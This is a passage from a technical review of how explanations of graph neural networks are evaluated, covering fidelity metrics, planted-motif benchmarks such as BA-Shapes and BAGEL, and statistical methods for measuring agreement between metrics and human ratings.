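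Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, raise two further objections to retraining methods of this kind. Each explainer is judged with a different model, and the pattern of deletions can reveal the label. For example, if an explainer removes ring bonds from toxic molecules and side-chain bonds from the others, a retrained model can learn to predict the label from which bonds are missing. They also criticise robust fidelity, which several of them helped develop, because a model may be unreliable even after small edits, and removing a tenth of a very large explanation is still a large edit.

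F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model once, on inputs with random parts missing, and uses the fine-tuned model to evaluate every explainer. During evaluation, it never removes a larger share of the input than β, the maximum used in fine-tuning. If β is 10% and an input has 1,000 elements, it removes at most 100, even if the explanation contains 500. In tests on images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered the known order of deliberately damaged explainers better than earlier metrics did. It prevents the deletions from leaking the label, but it still evaluates explanations on the fine-tuned model instead of the original.

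*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids that last problem for text by fine-tuning the model on masked inputs before explaining it. The fine-tuning did not reduce performance on any of the 16 datasets tested. The method requires control over training, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use.

### Training a new model to follow the explanation

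*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (February 2026) proposes a score that uses unfamiliar graphs as the test. Its premise is that if an explanation identifies the real causes of a label, a model that concentrates on those causes should perform better on new kinds of graph.

The procedure starts by taking the 30% of nodes that an explainer ranks highest in each graph and finding the connected fragment that occurs most often among them. It marks every copy of this fragment in the training graphs. A new GNN then trains on these graphs, with a penalty whenever its predictions are sensitive to unmarked nodes. Finally, the researchers test it on graphs that differ from the training data, for example by training on the lightest quarter of the molecules and testing on heavier ones. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage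 gain over a model trained without the penalty:

EGS = 100% × (accuracy with guidance − accuracy without) / accuracy without

If guidance raises accuracy on the new graphs from 0.80 to 0.84, the EGS is 5%.

The team trained 11,200 models, using two artificial datasets, two molecular datasets, four GNN designs and eight explainers. Guidance from reference explanations gave a positive score in all 32 settings in the main results, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. In the main comparison on MUTAG, most explainers also scored above zero but well below the reference. Input × Gradient scored below zero on two of the four splits.

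These gains are probably overstated, because the team tested each model on three other groups of graphs and reported only the best result. If guidance made no real difference and the three results were independent, the best would still be positive seven times out of eight. Even then, 32 positive scores in a row would be unlikely, so the reference explanations probably do help, but by less than reported.

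A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that an explainer is poor. On artificial graphs containing triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero because their most common fragment was a path of three nodes. Such paths are so common that the procedure marked every node as important, which left nothing to penalise. The score also depends on the GNN, since even the reference explanations scored below zero for GIN on two splits of one molecular dataset.

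EGS has the same weakness as GInX-Eval, because it evaluates a new model. It is also designed to find what causes the label, not what the original model used. An explanation that correctly showed that the chemist's model relies on chlorine would get a low score, since guiding another model towards chlorine would probably make that model perform worse. EGS could help a scientist looking for real causes, but an auditor can't use it to check whether an explanation is faithful.

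### Deleting an edge or silencing it

Robust fidelity, OAR and GInX-Eval all still need a way to remove an edge, either by deleting it or by keeping it and blocking its message. Di Mauro and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the effect of this choice and showed that it can favour explainers that use the same removal method internally.

They used nine datasets and three GNN designs. For each combination, they trained 40 models, with ten random seeds at each of four depths, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. Using each method, they removed the top-ranked 10% to 50% of edges and measured the area under the curve of changes in the model's output. GIN served as a control because it adds up messages, so the two methods should agree. The methods agreed to within 0.00001 on the logit on all nine datasets. GCN and GATv2 weight messages in ways that depend on which other edges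 are present, so the two methods can disagree. After they excluded models that had barely learned their task, 11 combinations of GCN or GATv2 with a dataset remained.

The clearest test scored a single ranking from GNNExplainer using both deletion and silencing. On the logit, the two scores clearly differed in seven of the 11 combinations, with silencing higher in five and deletion higher in two. On the predicted probability, they differed in nine, with silencing higher in six and deletion higher in three. For GCN, silencing scored up to 0.50 higher on the logit, on one artificial dataset, and deletion up to 0.60 higher, on a set of Reddit discussions. Because either method can give the higher score, no standard correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

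A GNN treats each undirected edge as two directed ones, and whether these are removed separately or together also affects the result. The main experiment ranked and removed them separately. With Integrated Gradients, the relative scores of two rankings depended on the removal method in 10 of the 11 combinations. When the team treated both directions as one edge, this happened in all 11.

The GNNExplainer results are exploratory, partly because rerunning it on the same graph often gave a very different ranking. Only three of the 11 combinations used GATv2, and all three were with molecules. Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that either removal method is correct. Deletion suits questions about what the model would predict if a link did not exist, while silencing suits questions about how much the message along that link contributed. Both still have the out-of-distribution problem, because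 deletion can create impossible molecules and silencing can create internal calculations that never occurred in training.

### Did anyone check the repairs against people?

Only Fang and colleagues report a user study. They showed each of 100 volunteers five handwritten digits, converted to graphs, with the model's predictions. The volunteers ranked five randomly chosen subgraphs of each digit by how well they explained the prediction. Fang and colleagues report that OAR and SimOAR agreed best with the volunteers, but they show only some of the examples and give no figure for the agreement. The result may not carry over to molecules, which are harder to judge than digits. The volunteers saw only the model's predictions, so their rankings measured plausibility.

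The abstract of *GInX-Eval* states that its results "align with human evaluation", but the human evaluation here is the set of reference explanations supplied with the datasets, and the paper contains no user study. For EGS, experts helped identify the substructures used as reference explanations for the molecules, but nobody rated the explainers' output. Di Mauro and colleagues had no human raters either, and they did not try to establish which explanations were better.

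## Can a planted answer serve as the standard?

Researchers tested most of those repairs against planted motifs, the small patterns that dataset builders insert to determine the label and then treat as the correct explanation. A planted motif is a sound standard only if the model relies on it, and a model can be perfectly accurate without doing so. Newer benchmarks only reduce this problem.

### How a planted benchmark works

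The best-known example is BA-Shapes, which comes from the GNNExplainer paper. It starts with a random graph in which new nodes tend to link to well-connected ones, then adds five-node "houses" attached at random places and a few random edges. In the version described in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, a GNN predicts whether each node is in a house. If a node is in a house, that house is the correct explanation.

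A house has six edges. Four form a square, and the other two form a roof, which makes a triangle with the top of the square. Suppose an explainer returns some edges, of which TP are in the house and FP are not, and it misses FN of the house's edges. The usual overlap scores are:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Jaccard = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard |
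|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole house | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Square only | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Triangle only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| House plus six other edges | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The last two explanations tie on F1 and Jaccard, although one omits half the house and the other includes the whole house along with many irrelevant edges. F1 and Jaccard always rank two individual explanations in the same order, because Jaccard equals F1 / (2 − F1).

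Some papers report ROC AUC instead, which is the chance that an explainer ranks a random house edge above a random other edge. This can make a poor explanation look good. For example, if an explainer ranks the 1,000 edges of a graph with 20 irrelevant edges first and the six house edges next, its ROC AUC is 0.98, because 974 of the 994 other edges rank below the house. But a user who looks at the top 20 edges sees none of the house, and the average precision is only 0.14.

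### Models that don't need the whole motif

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) finds common pitfalls in the metrics researchers use and in how they generate synthetic data and present explanations. In BA-Shapes, a GNN may need only part of the house. If it relied on the square alone, a faithful explanation would leave out the two roof edges and get an F1 of 0.80, while an explanation that included them would get 1.00.

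*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) identified several such problems, which *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises. A model can detect only one class's motif and predict the other class by default, through the constant (bias) terms in its layers. A faithful explainer then cannot find the unused motif. A model may also need only part of a motif, as with the square. It may be poorly trained, or its architecture may make it rely on nodes outside the motif. In each case, the explainer gets a lower score because of how the model behaves.

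Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a shortcut in three of the four planted-motif datasets they tested. In one of them, BA-2Motifs, the houses have one more edge than the five-node cycles, so the average number of edges at each node (the average degree) is always 2.08 in graphs with a house and 2.00 in graphs with a cycle. A model can use this difference to classify every graph correctly without recognising either shape.

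The team trained three kinds of GNN, all of which reached 100% accuracy. They then explained the predictions with three methods: GNNExplainer, CAM and Integrated Gradients (IG). GNNExplainer's match with the planted motifs was mostly close to that of random scores, so the team considered its explanations unreliable and did not analyse them further. They compared the explanations from CAM and IG with two possible answers. One was the planted motif. The other was the set of nodes with more than three edges, which push up the average degree. The scores for BA-2Motifs are ROC AUCs, so 0.5 is chance:

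| GNN | Planted motif, CAM | Planted motif, IG | High-degree nodes, CAM | High-degree nodes, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.769 | 0.776 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 0.911 | 1.000 | 0.812 | 0.412 |
| GC | 0.843 | 0.893 | 0.965 | 0.958 |

A benchmark that used only the planted motif would have given CAM and IG lower scores on GESN, even though their explanations perfectly matched the other answer, the high-degree nodes. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned this shortcut, while GIN and GC relied more on the planted rule. But on this dataset, both explainers matched the high-degree nodes better than the motif for GC, which suggests that GC also relied more on the shortcut.

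The argument is also somewhat circular, because it uses explainers to find out what the models do and then uses the result to judge a test of explainers. Changing the graphs would give more direct evidence. Adding one edge to a cycle graph, far from the cycle, would raise the graph's average degree to 2.08. A model that relied on average degree should then switch its prediction to "house", while a model that recognised the shapes should not.

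*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compared ten explainers on eight GNN designs using only synthetic data, because no other data came with known answers. It still urges researchers to recheck these benchmarks for shortcuts and to confirm that the reference explanations are minimal. *Zorro* (2021), which introduced the explainer of that name, compares collecting a true explanation to asking a trained model what it was thinking. Dataset builders know how they made the labels, but this doesn't tell them how a trained model predicts those labels.

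### Motifs that are too easy to find

Even if the model does use the motif, a high overlap score may be weak evidence that the explainer works. In BA-Shapes, the house surrounds the node being explained, so a method that highlights nearby edges will often find much of it. Faber and colleagues warn that nearest neighbours and personalized PageRank can exploit this. Personalized PageRank ignores the GNN and scores nodes by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the starting node visits them. In tests by Amara and colleagues, it performed best on synthetic benchmarks, while gradient-based explainers did better on more complex graphs. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* warns that even randomly chosen nodes or edges can recover the reference explanations in some existing datasets. Because these baselines can score well without using the GNN, they weaken overlap as evidence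 of a good explanation, just as edge betweenness weakened agreement with the eBay experts.

### Harder and more realistic motifs

*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* introduces GraphXAI, a library of datasets and metrics, and ShapeGGen, which generates artificial graphs. ShapeGGen grows a small graph around each copy of a motif, then links the small graphs together. A node's label depends on how many motifs touch its immediate neighbourhood, and in the standard version that number is one or two. Users can vary the motif, the size of the graph, and how similar linked nodes are.

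GraphXAI also allows for several correct answers. It compares an explanation with each one and keeps the best match:

accuracy = highest Jaccard overlap with any valid answer

If a molecule contains two benzene rings and the label is "contains benzene", an explainer that highlights either ring alone scores 1.00. An explainer that highlights both scores 0.50, even if the model used both, unless the benchmark also lists the pair as an answer.

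Explainers did badly on the standard ShapeGGen graphs. SubgraphX had the highest accuracy, 0.324, which is roughly the score for an explanation that contains half the correct nodes and an equal number of wrong ones. Random explanations scored 0.148, ahead of three of the eight explainers, including GNNExplainer at 0.102. Unfaithfulness was about 60% lower when the motif was a triangle than when it was a house, so results from small motifs may not carry over to larger ones.

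ShapeGGen's designers state that it avoids the problems Faber and colleagues identified, but two of them could still occur under its published design. First, some node features correlate with the label, so a GNN could rely on those features and make little use of the motifs, although the benchmark does provide a separate reference answer for features. Second, the reference answer for nodes includes every motif node within the GNN's reach, which is up to three steps for a three-layer model. The label depends only on motifs that touch the immediate neighbourhood, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly could ignore some of the nodes marked as important.

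A more recent approach takes the motifs from real data. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, search molecular datasets with the Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, which first colours each atom by its element, then repeatedly recolours it based on its neighbours' colours. After three rounds, two atoms with the same colour have surroundings that a three-layer message-passing GNN can't tell apart. The method looks for groups of molecules in which one of these local patterns separates the classes, and treats that pattern as the correct explanation.

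The team released 15 datasets, called OpenGraphXAI, and code that can generate more than 2,000 others. The patterns come from real molecules, and a GNN can learn them. But if the selected molecules also differ in a second pattern, as they easily could in chemistry, the GNN may use that one instead. The team describes its answers as a "proxy" for the correct ones.

### Checking that the model took the bait

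In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) try to get evidence that the model uses what they plant. In a real citation network, they find papers that a trained GNN misclassifies, link each one to ten training papers that have its correct label, and retrain the GNN. If the model now classifies the paper correctly, it has probably used the new links, called decoys, so a good explanation should contain them. On Cora, a GCN correctly classified 79 of the 88 papers it had misclassified before the decoys were added.

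This is better evidence than high accuracy on a planted dataset, because the prediction changed after the links were added. It still doesn't show that all ten links mattered. Retraining also changes the whole model, so some predictions may have improved for other reasons. Because every decoy is a direct neighbour, a method that returned all of a paper's neighbours would find all ten without using the model, and the results don't include that baseline. Rathee and colleagues advise using the test with care, since links that change a model's decision are not always easy to find.

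The decoy test, which they call correctness, is one of four in BAGEL. The others measure faithfulness, sparsity and plausibility. One of the faithfulness metrics, RDT-Fidelity, keeps the features in the explanation, replaces all the others with random values drawn from the dataset, and counts how often the prediction stays the same. For a GCN on Cora, the two tests rank the explainers quite differently:

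| Explainer | RDT-Fidelity | F1 for finding decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Zorro | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Empty explanation | 0.15 | – |

Zorro's high fidelity is less impressive because the same four researchers developed Zorro, RDT-Fidelity and BAGEL. GNNExplainer's F1 score for decoys could not exceed 0.67, because it had to return 20 nodes when only ten were decoys.

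To measure plausibility, the team turned film reviews into graphs and compared explanations with the passages that people had marked as reasons for a review's rating. GradCAM's soft masks matched these passages best on all four GNNs, scoring 0.67 each time. When the team converted the masks to hard ones by keeping every node above the average weight, GradCAM came last on all four, with F1 scores of 0.34 or 0.35. The cut-off alone caused this drop in rank, because the human marks and the explainer's weights were the same in both comparisons.

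Rathee and colleagues found no clear winner across the four tests. They also warn that a low plausibility score can't show whether the explainer is poor or the model doesn't reason as people do.

### When several explanations are correct

In a knowledge graph, logical rules can supply the reference answers. *A Simplified Benchmark for Non-ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue, 2021) introduces two datasets about royal families in which each predicted link has exactly one correct explanation. One rule states that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Given that Princess Marie Anne's parent was Louis XIV and his parent was Anne of Austria, a program deduces that Anne was Marie Anne's grandparent and records those two facts as the explanation.

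This was a clear improvement on earlier evaluations. ExplaiNE's developers had tested their explainer for predicted links on film recommendations by checking whether the films it gave as reasons shared genres with the recommended film. Gandon, Halliwell and Lecue call that test very limited in *Evaluation d’explications pour la prédiction de liens dans les graphes de connaissances*.

On the royal families, GNNExplainer found every correct fact but often returned too many others, up to 20 facts on average. Its precision on grandparents was 0.067. For marriages, where the correct explanation is the same marriage recorded in the other direction, GNNExplainer beat ExplaiNE on F1 (0.792 against 0.650) but lost on Jaccard (0.328 against 0.388). Halliwell and colleagues attribute this disagreement to GNNExplainer's high recall and conclude that F1 is unsuitable for the task.

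The figures don't support that conclusion. F1 and Jaccard can disagree only because of how a researcher averages them. When recall is perfect, an explanation's Jaccard score equals its precision, so GNNExplainer's average precision and average Jaccard score should match. But its precision for marriages, 0.656, is twice its Jaccard score, and its precision for grandparents is half its Jaccard score of 0.133. The team must have calculated the two scores in different ways or made an error, which may explain why F1 and Jaccard disagree.

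Most links have more than one possible explanation. Someone's brother might be the son of the same father, the son of the same mother, or the brother of a known sister. *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue) therefore introduces FrenchRoyalty-200k, which covers six family relations with three to nine possible explanations each. Some rules are always true. Others are only partial explanations because they leave out something, such as a person's gender, and the program applies these only to links already known to be correct.

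The team then asked 42 people of 11 nationalities, with and without a background in computer science, to score the explanations. *Evaluating Explanations of Relational Graph Convolutional Network Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs* (Halliwell, 2022) reports that participants saw all the possible explanations for each relation and scored how intuitive each one was. The team averaged the scores, rescaled them to between 0 and 1, and rounded them to the nearest tenth. People scored each type of explanation once, so the same scores apply to more than 200,000 facts.

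The scores enter the evaluation as weights in generalized precision and recall, which come from research on document search. In their original form, these are:

generalized precision = total weight of the items returned / number of items returned

generalized recall = total weight of the items returned / total weight of all relevant items

Wrong facts have a weight of 0. If an explainer returns exactly the facts in a valid explanation that users scored at 0.4, its ordinary precision is 1 but its generalized precision is 0.4. The team also reports generalized F1, which is the harmonic mean of generalized precision and generalized recall, and max-Jaccard, which measures the best overlap with any valid explanation and ignores the users' scores.

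| Relation | Generalized F1, GNNExplainer | Generalized F1, ExplaiNE | Max-Jaccard, GNNExplainer | Max-Jaccard, ExplaiNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.083 | 0.165 | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| Brother | 0.180 | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.270 |
| Sister | 0.126 | 0.200 | 0.151 | 0.237 |
| Grandparent | 0.129 | 0.177 | 0.102 | 0.145 |
| Child | 0.114 | 0.180 | 0.125 | 0.187 |
| Parent | 0.095 | 0.195 | 0.120 | 0.225 |
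| All | 0.114 | 0.182 | 0.110 | 0.174 |

ExplaiNE outperformed the other explainer on every relation, but both scored poorly. Max-Jaccard puts them in the same order as generalized F1 every time, so the users' scores made no difference to which explainer did better. The scores did help the team see that the explainers often returned explanations with the most common user scores rather than the highest.

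The weights also change what the metric measures. The 42 people judged family rules and never saw a model, so their scores measure plausibility. Generalized F1 combines this human standard with a logical one, and neither comes from the model. If the model relied on a rule that people found unintuitive, an explainer that reported this correctly would score lower on both precision and recall.

The model was correct about 81% of the time, and even its correct predictions need not follow the rules. It learns a vector for each person and each relation, and those vectors may not capture every rule the program used. Halliwell leaves open whether a bad explanation comes from the explainer or from the vectors, and proposes testing whether small changes in the model's accuracy change the explanations.

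## How is agreement between a metric and a human judgement measured?

Researchers usually measure agreement between a metric and human ratings of the same explanatory subgraphs with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The correlation is hard to interpret on its own. With only four explainers, the two rankings can match perfectly by chance. Disagreement among raters lowers the correlation, and a metric can match human ratings simply because both give larger explanations higher scores.

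### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of items. A pair is concordant if both measures put the same item ahead, and discordant if they disagree:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Here n is the number of items, so the denominator is the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that the two measures put 80% of pairs in the same order. Fang and colleagues counted how often each metric put two explainers in the right order, which gives the same information on a different scale. Getting 14 of 15 pairs right is equivalent to a tau of 0.87.

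Spearman's rho uses d, the difference between an item's two ranks:

rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Because of the squaring, an item that is three places out costs nine times as much as an item that is one place out.

Tan and colleagues used both coefficients to test F_NS, their combined score for necessity and sufficiency. They compared it with two measures of how well each explainer found the planted motifs. These are the results on BA-Shapes, where Gem is an explainer that trains a network to generate explanations:

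| Explainer | F_NS (%) | F1 (%) | Accuracy (%) | Average edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 72.07 | 66.61 | 96.37 | 6.21 |
| Gem | 56.45 | 64.16 | 96.97 | 6.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 55.91 | 60.08 | 95.25 | 6.00 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 53.18 | 56.79 | 94.39 | 5.79 |

F_NS and F1 put the explainers in the same order, so all six pairs are concordant and both coefficients are 1. On accuracy, CF² and Gem swap places. That leaves five concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67, and rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.80. (The paper gives 0.66 and 0.79.) The other two datasets gave similar results:

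| Dataset | F_NS and F1: tau | F_NS and F1: rho | F_NS and accuracy: tau | F_NS and accuracy: rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Tree-Cycles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Molecules with nitrobenzene | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that when the correct explanation is unknown, F_NS can be trusted to favour the same explainers as the traditional scores would.

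### How much can four explainers prove?

This study uses a planted motif as its standard, or nitrobenzene for the molecules, and includes no human ratings. The table therefore does not directly measure agreement with human judgement.

This agreement is also weaker evidence about the motifs than a row of ones makes it seem. Four explainers can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match has a 1 in 24 chance of occurring at random. A two-sided test also counts a perfect reversal, which raises the chance to 1 in 12, so even a tau of 1 on a single dataset isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A tau of 0.67 or better has a 1 in 6 chance of occurring at random.

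The order on BA-Shapes is also fragile. Gem leads GNNExplainer by 0.54 points on F_NS. The test set is a fifth of the dataset's 700 nodes, so a different outcome on one or two test nodes could reverse their order and lower tau to 0.67.

CF² ranked first on F1 on all three datasets. It also ranked first on F_NS each time, which is unsurprising because it optimises something close to F_NS. The other three explainers ranked in a different order on each dataset, and their F_NS order matched their F1 order every time. A match would happen by chance one time in six on each dataset, so three matches would happen by chance once in 216 if the datasets were independent. F_NS probably carries some information about the motifs, at least for these three explainers.

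The choice of explainers can raise tau too. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanation metrics on a logistic regression, a model simple enough for researchers to see which features it relies on. On census data about income, comprehensiveness (the same formula as Fidelity+) ranked six explainers, and its ranking had a tau of 0.73 with the ranking based on the true features. But one of the six was the logistic regression's own explanation, which is correct by definition, and another picked features at random. Almost any metric should put these two first and last. Among the other four, tau falls to 0.33. The paper's own metric, which changes the chosen features instead of deleting them, had a tau of 1 either way.

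Some studies instead report Pearson's r, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. It can be high even when the metric puts many pairs of systems in the wrong order. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) gives figures for BLEU, a machine translation metric. Across four Czech–English systems, r was 0.971 and tau was 1. Across 11 German–English systems, r was still 0.923, but tau was only 0.564, which means that BLEU put 12 of the 55 pairs in the wrong order. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns that one exceptionally good or bad system can also inflate r.

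Tau suits metrics because people use them to decide which of two systems is better. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) chooses tau-b, a version that adjusts for ties, for this reason. No version of tau helps if a metric is saturated, because explainers that all tie have no order to compare.

### Ranking explainers and ranking explanations

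A researcher choosing an explainer wants to know which one is best on average. A chemist looking at one molecule wants to know whether this explanation is better than another explanation of the same molecule. These questions need different calculations, which *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out for generated text. Applied to explanations, they are:

explainer-level agreement = correlation between the explainers' average metric scores and their average ratings

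item-level agreement = correlation between metric scores and ratings within one molecule, averaged over molecules

In an invented example, three explainers, X, Y and Z, each explain three molecules:

| Molecule | Ratings of X, Y, Z | Metric scores of X, Y, Z | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | −1 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | −1 |
| Average scores | 4.0, 3.3, 2.7 | 0.57, 0.43, 0.30 | 1 |

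The averages are in the same order, so explainer-level tau is 1. But item-level tau is the average of 1, −1 and −1, which is −0.33. The large differences on the first molecule dominate the averages, while on the other two the metric's ranking is the reverse of people's. The metric would therefore help the researcher compare explainers but mislead the chemist about two of the three molecules.

Some studies instead compute one correlation across all the explanations. If some molecules are easy to explain, every explainer may get high ratings and high metric scores on them. The pooled correlation will then be high even if the metric can't distinguish better from worse explanations of the same molecule.

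Human ratings can depend more on the item being summarised than on the system that wrote the summary. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) analysed crowdworkers' ratings of 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems about 100 news articles. Differences between the news articles accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in ratings. Differences between the systems accounted for about 1%, no more than expected by chance, so a metric's agreement with these ratings is not evidence that it can tell good systems from bad ones.

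In research on text, metrics tend to agree with human judgements better on whole systems than on single sentences, according to a review, *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025). In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), every sentence-level correlation was significant, but only one system-level correlation was. This doesn't necessarily contradict the review, because the study had far more sentences than systems, which makes significance easier to reach, and most of the sentence-level correlations were only moderate (0.49 to 0.59).

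A metric may also be too inconsistent to judge single explanations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) studied heat maps that show which pixels matter to an image classifier. They tested whether a metric ranked the heat-map methods consistently across images, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. They found that the rankings could be inconsistent, so a method's good average score is a poor guide to how well it explains a particular image.

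Averaging over explanation sizes raises the same problem. In one *F-Fidelity* test with deliberately damaged explanations of images, where the ideal correlation was −1, ordinary Fidelity+ scored −0.68 when Zheng and colleagues combined all sizes before correlating, but only −0.36 when they correlated at each size separately and averaged the results.

### How noisy raters cap the correlation

Even a perfect metric can't agree perfectly with inconsistent people. Suppose each rating is the explanation's true quality plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true quality, and it is also the correlation to expect between two independent raters. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the highest correlation that any metric can expect to reach:

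ceiling = √(variance of true quality / variance of ratings) = √reliability

If single-rater reliability is 0.5, a noiseless metric that measured true quality exactly would still correlate with one person's ratings at only about 0.71. Averaging several raters cancels some of the error. The reliability of an average of n raters follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, which *SCRIBE* (2026) uses to predict the effect of adding raters:

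reliability of n raters = n × R / (1 + (n − 1) × R)

R is the reliability of one rater. For five raters and R = 0.5, this gives 2.5/3, or 0.83, and a ceiling of 0.91. Narayanan's crowdworkers came close to these values when they rated coherence, with a reliability of 0.493 for one rater and 0.829 for five, and a ceiling of 0.911.

Many tasks are harder to agree on. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and single-rating reliability was only 0.138. The table compares the ceilings:

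| Raters per item | Ceiling if R = 0.5 | Ceiling if R = 0.138 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The street study averaged 7.4 ratings per photograph and estimated that noise in the ratings limited any model's correlation with them to a ceiling of 0.737. Its own model reached 0.262. Dividing that by the ceiling gives 0.355, an estimate of the model's correlation with noise-free ratings, so noise explains only a small part of the low correlation.

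For graphs, the average agreement among eBay's fraud experts was 0.532. If that can be treated as the reliability of a single rater, the highest correlation a metric could be expected to reach would be roughly 0.73 with one expert's ratings and 0.83 with the average of two experts' ratings.

Noise in the metric lowers the ceiling further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) multiplies the two reliabilities before taking the square root. If rerunning an explainer changes its explanations enough to reduce the metric's reliability to 0.6, the ceiling with five raters is √(0.83 × 0.6), or 0.71, about the same as with one rater and a noiseless metric.

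All of this assumes that raters' errors are independent. If everyone shares a liking for large, tidy diagrams, the formula counts that liking as true quality, so ratings can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Narayanan's summaries were rated by three experts as well as by crowdworkers. Each group's average was reliable, but the two averages were almost uncorrelated (0.006 to 0.072). A language model used as an automatic judge correlated at 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The experts had seen one another's scores before their second round, so the groups differed in procedure as well as expertise, and Narayanan doesn't claim that either was right. But if a study reported only "correlation with humans", the same judge could appear good or useless depending on which group supplied the ratings.

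### When size explains the agreement

Adding edges often improves Fidelity−, and people may also prefer larger explanations, as the raters of KGExplainer perhaps did. A metric and a rating could then agree without the metric detecting anything else that people value. Partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left after removing the straight-line effect of size from both:

partial correlation = (r_mh − r_ms × r_hs) / √((1 − r_ms²)(1 − r_hs²))

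The letters stand for the metric (m), the human rating (h) and the explanation's size (s). Suppose the metric correlates with the rating at 0.5, and both correlate with size at 0.7. The partial correlation between the metric and the rating, controlling for size, is (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.02. Counting edges would then predict the ratings better than the metric does, and the metric would add almost nothing to that prediction.

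Size could also explain some of the agreement between F_NS and F1 in Tan and colleagues' study. On BA-Shapes, ranking the explainers by their average number of edges gives the same order as both scores, except that Gem and GNNExplainer tie. Those two were set to the motif's size, while the others chose their own. Size doesn't reproduce the order on Tree-Cycles or the molecules, so it can't account for all the results. Four explainers are too few for a useful partial correlation.

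Controlling for size can also remove real agreement. If chemists prefer a larger explanation because it shows the whole nitro group instead of half of it, its size is part of what makes it good. Researchers should therefore report the correlation with and without the control. They can also compare explanations of equal size, as Musiał and colleagues did with the chemists who judged solubility.

In work on text, *BenGER* (2026) found correlations of about 0.7 between word-overlap metrics and human grades for answers to German legal problems. Controlling for length weakened these correlations but left much of the agreement in place. Other simple measures are worth checking too. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) found that two simple measures of overlap with the source text predicted people's scores for groundedness better than two trained metrics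 did. For graphs, the equivalent would be to test whether edge betweenness or distance from the node being explained predicts the ratings as well as the metric does.

### What a validation study should report

Readers first need to know who the raters were, what they saw, what question they answered, how many people rated each explanation and how reliable the raters were. Publishing every individual rating lets others check whether different groups agree. Narayanan found that only one of 13 datasets for validating automatic judges allowed this check on individual items.

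Cumlin suggests at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. Adding molecules makes each explainer's average more precise but doesn't increase the number of explainers. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 across five language models were not significant. With ten explainers and no ties, tau has to reach about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level. The study should name every explainer and include some that are close in quality. If an explainer optimises the metric under test, the study should also report the result without it.

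Every correlation should be reported with a confidence interval. A correlation of 0.5 from 20 independent explanations has a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.77, and with 100 explanations the interval is still 0.34 to 0.63. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports correlations with human ratings of 0.275 for one automatic judge and 0.340 for another, but the intervals (0.145 to 0.405 and 0.178 to 0.491) overlap too much to show which judge is better. Explanations of the same molecule aren't independent, so researchers should compute intervals by resampling whole molecules, as Narayanan did with news articles. To generalise to new raters or explainers, they also have to account for variation among them.

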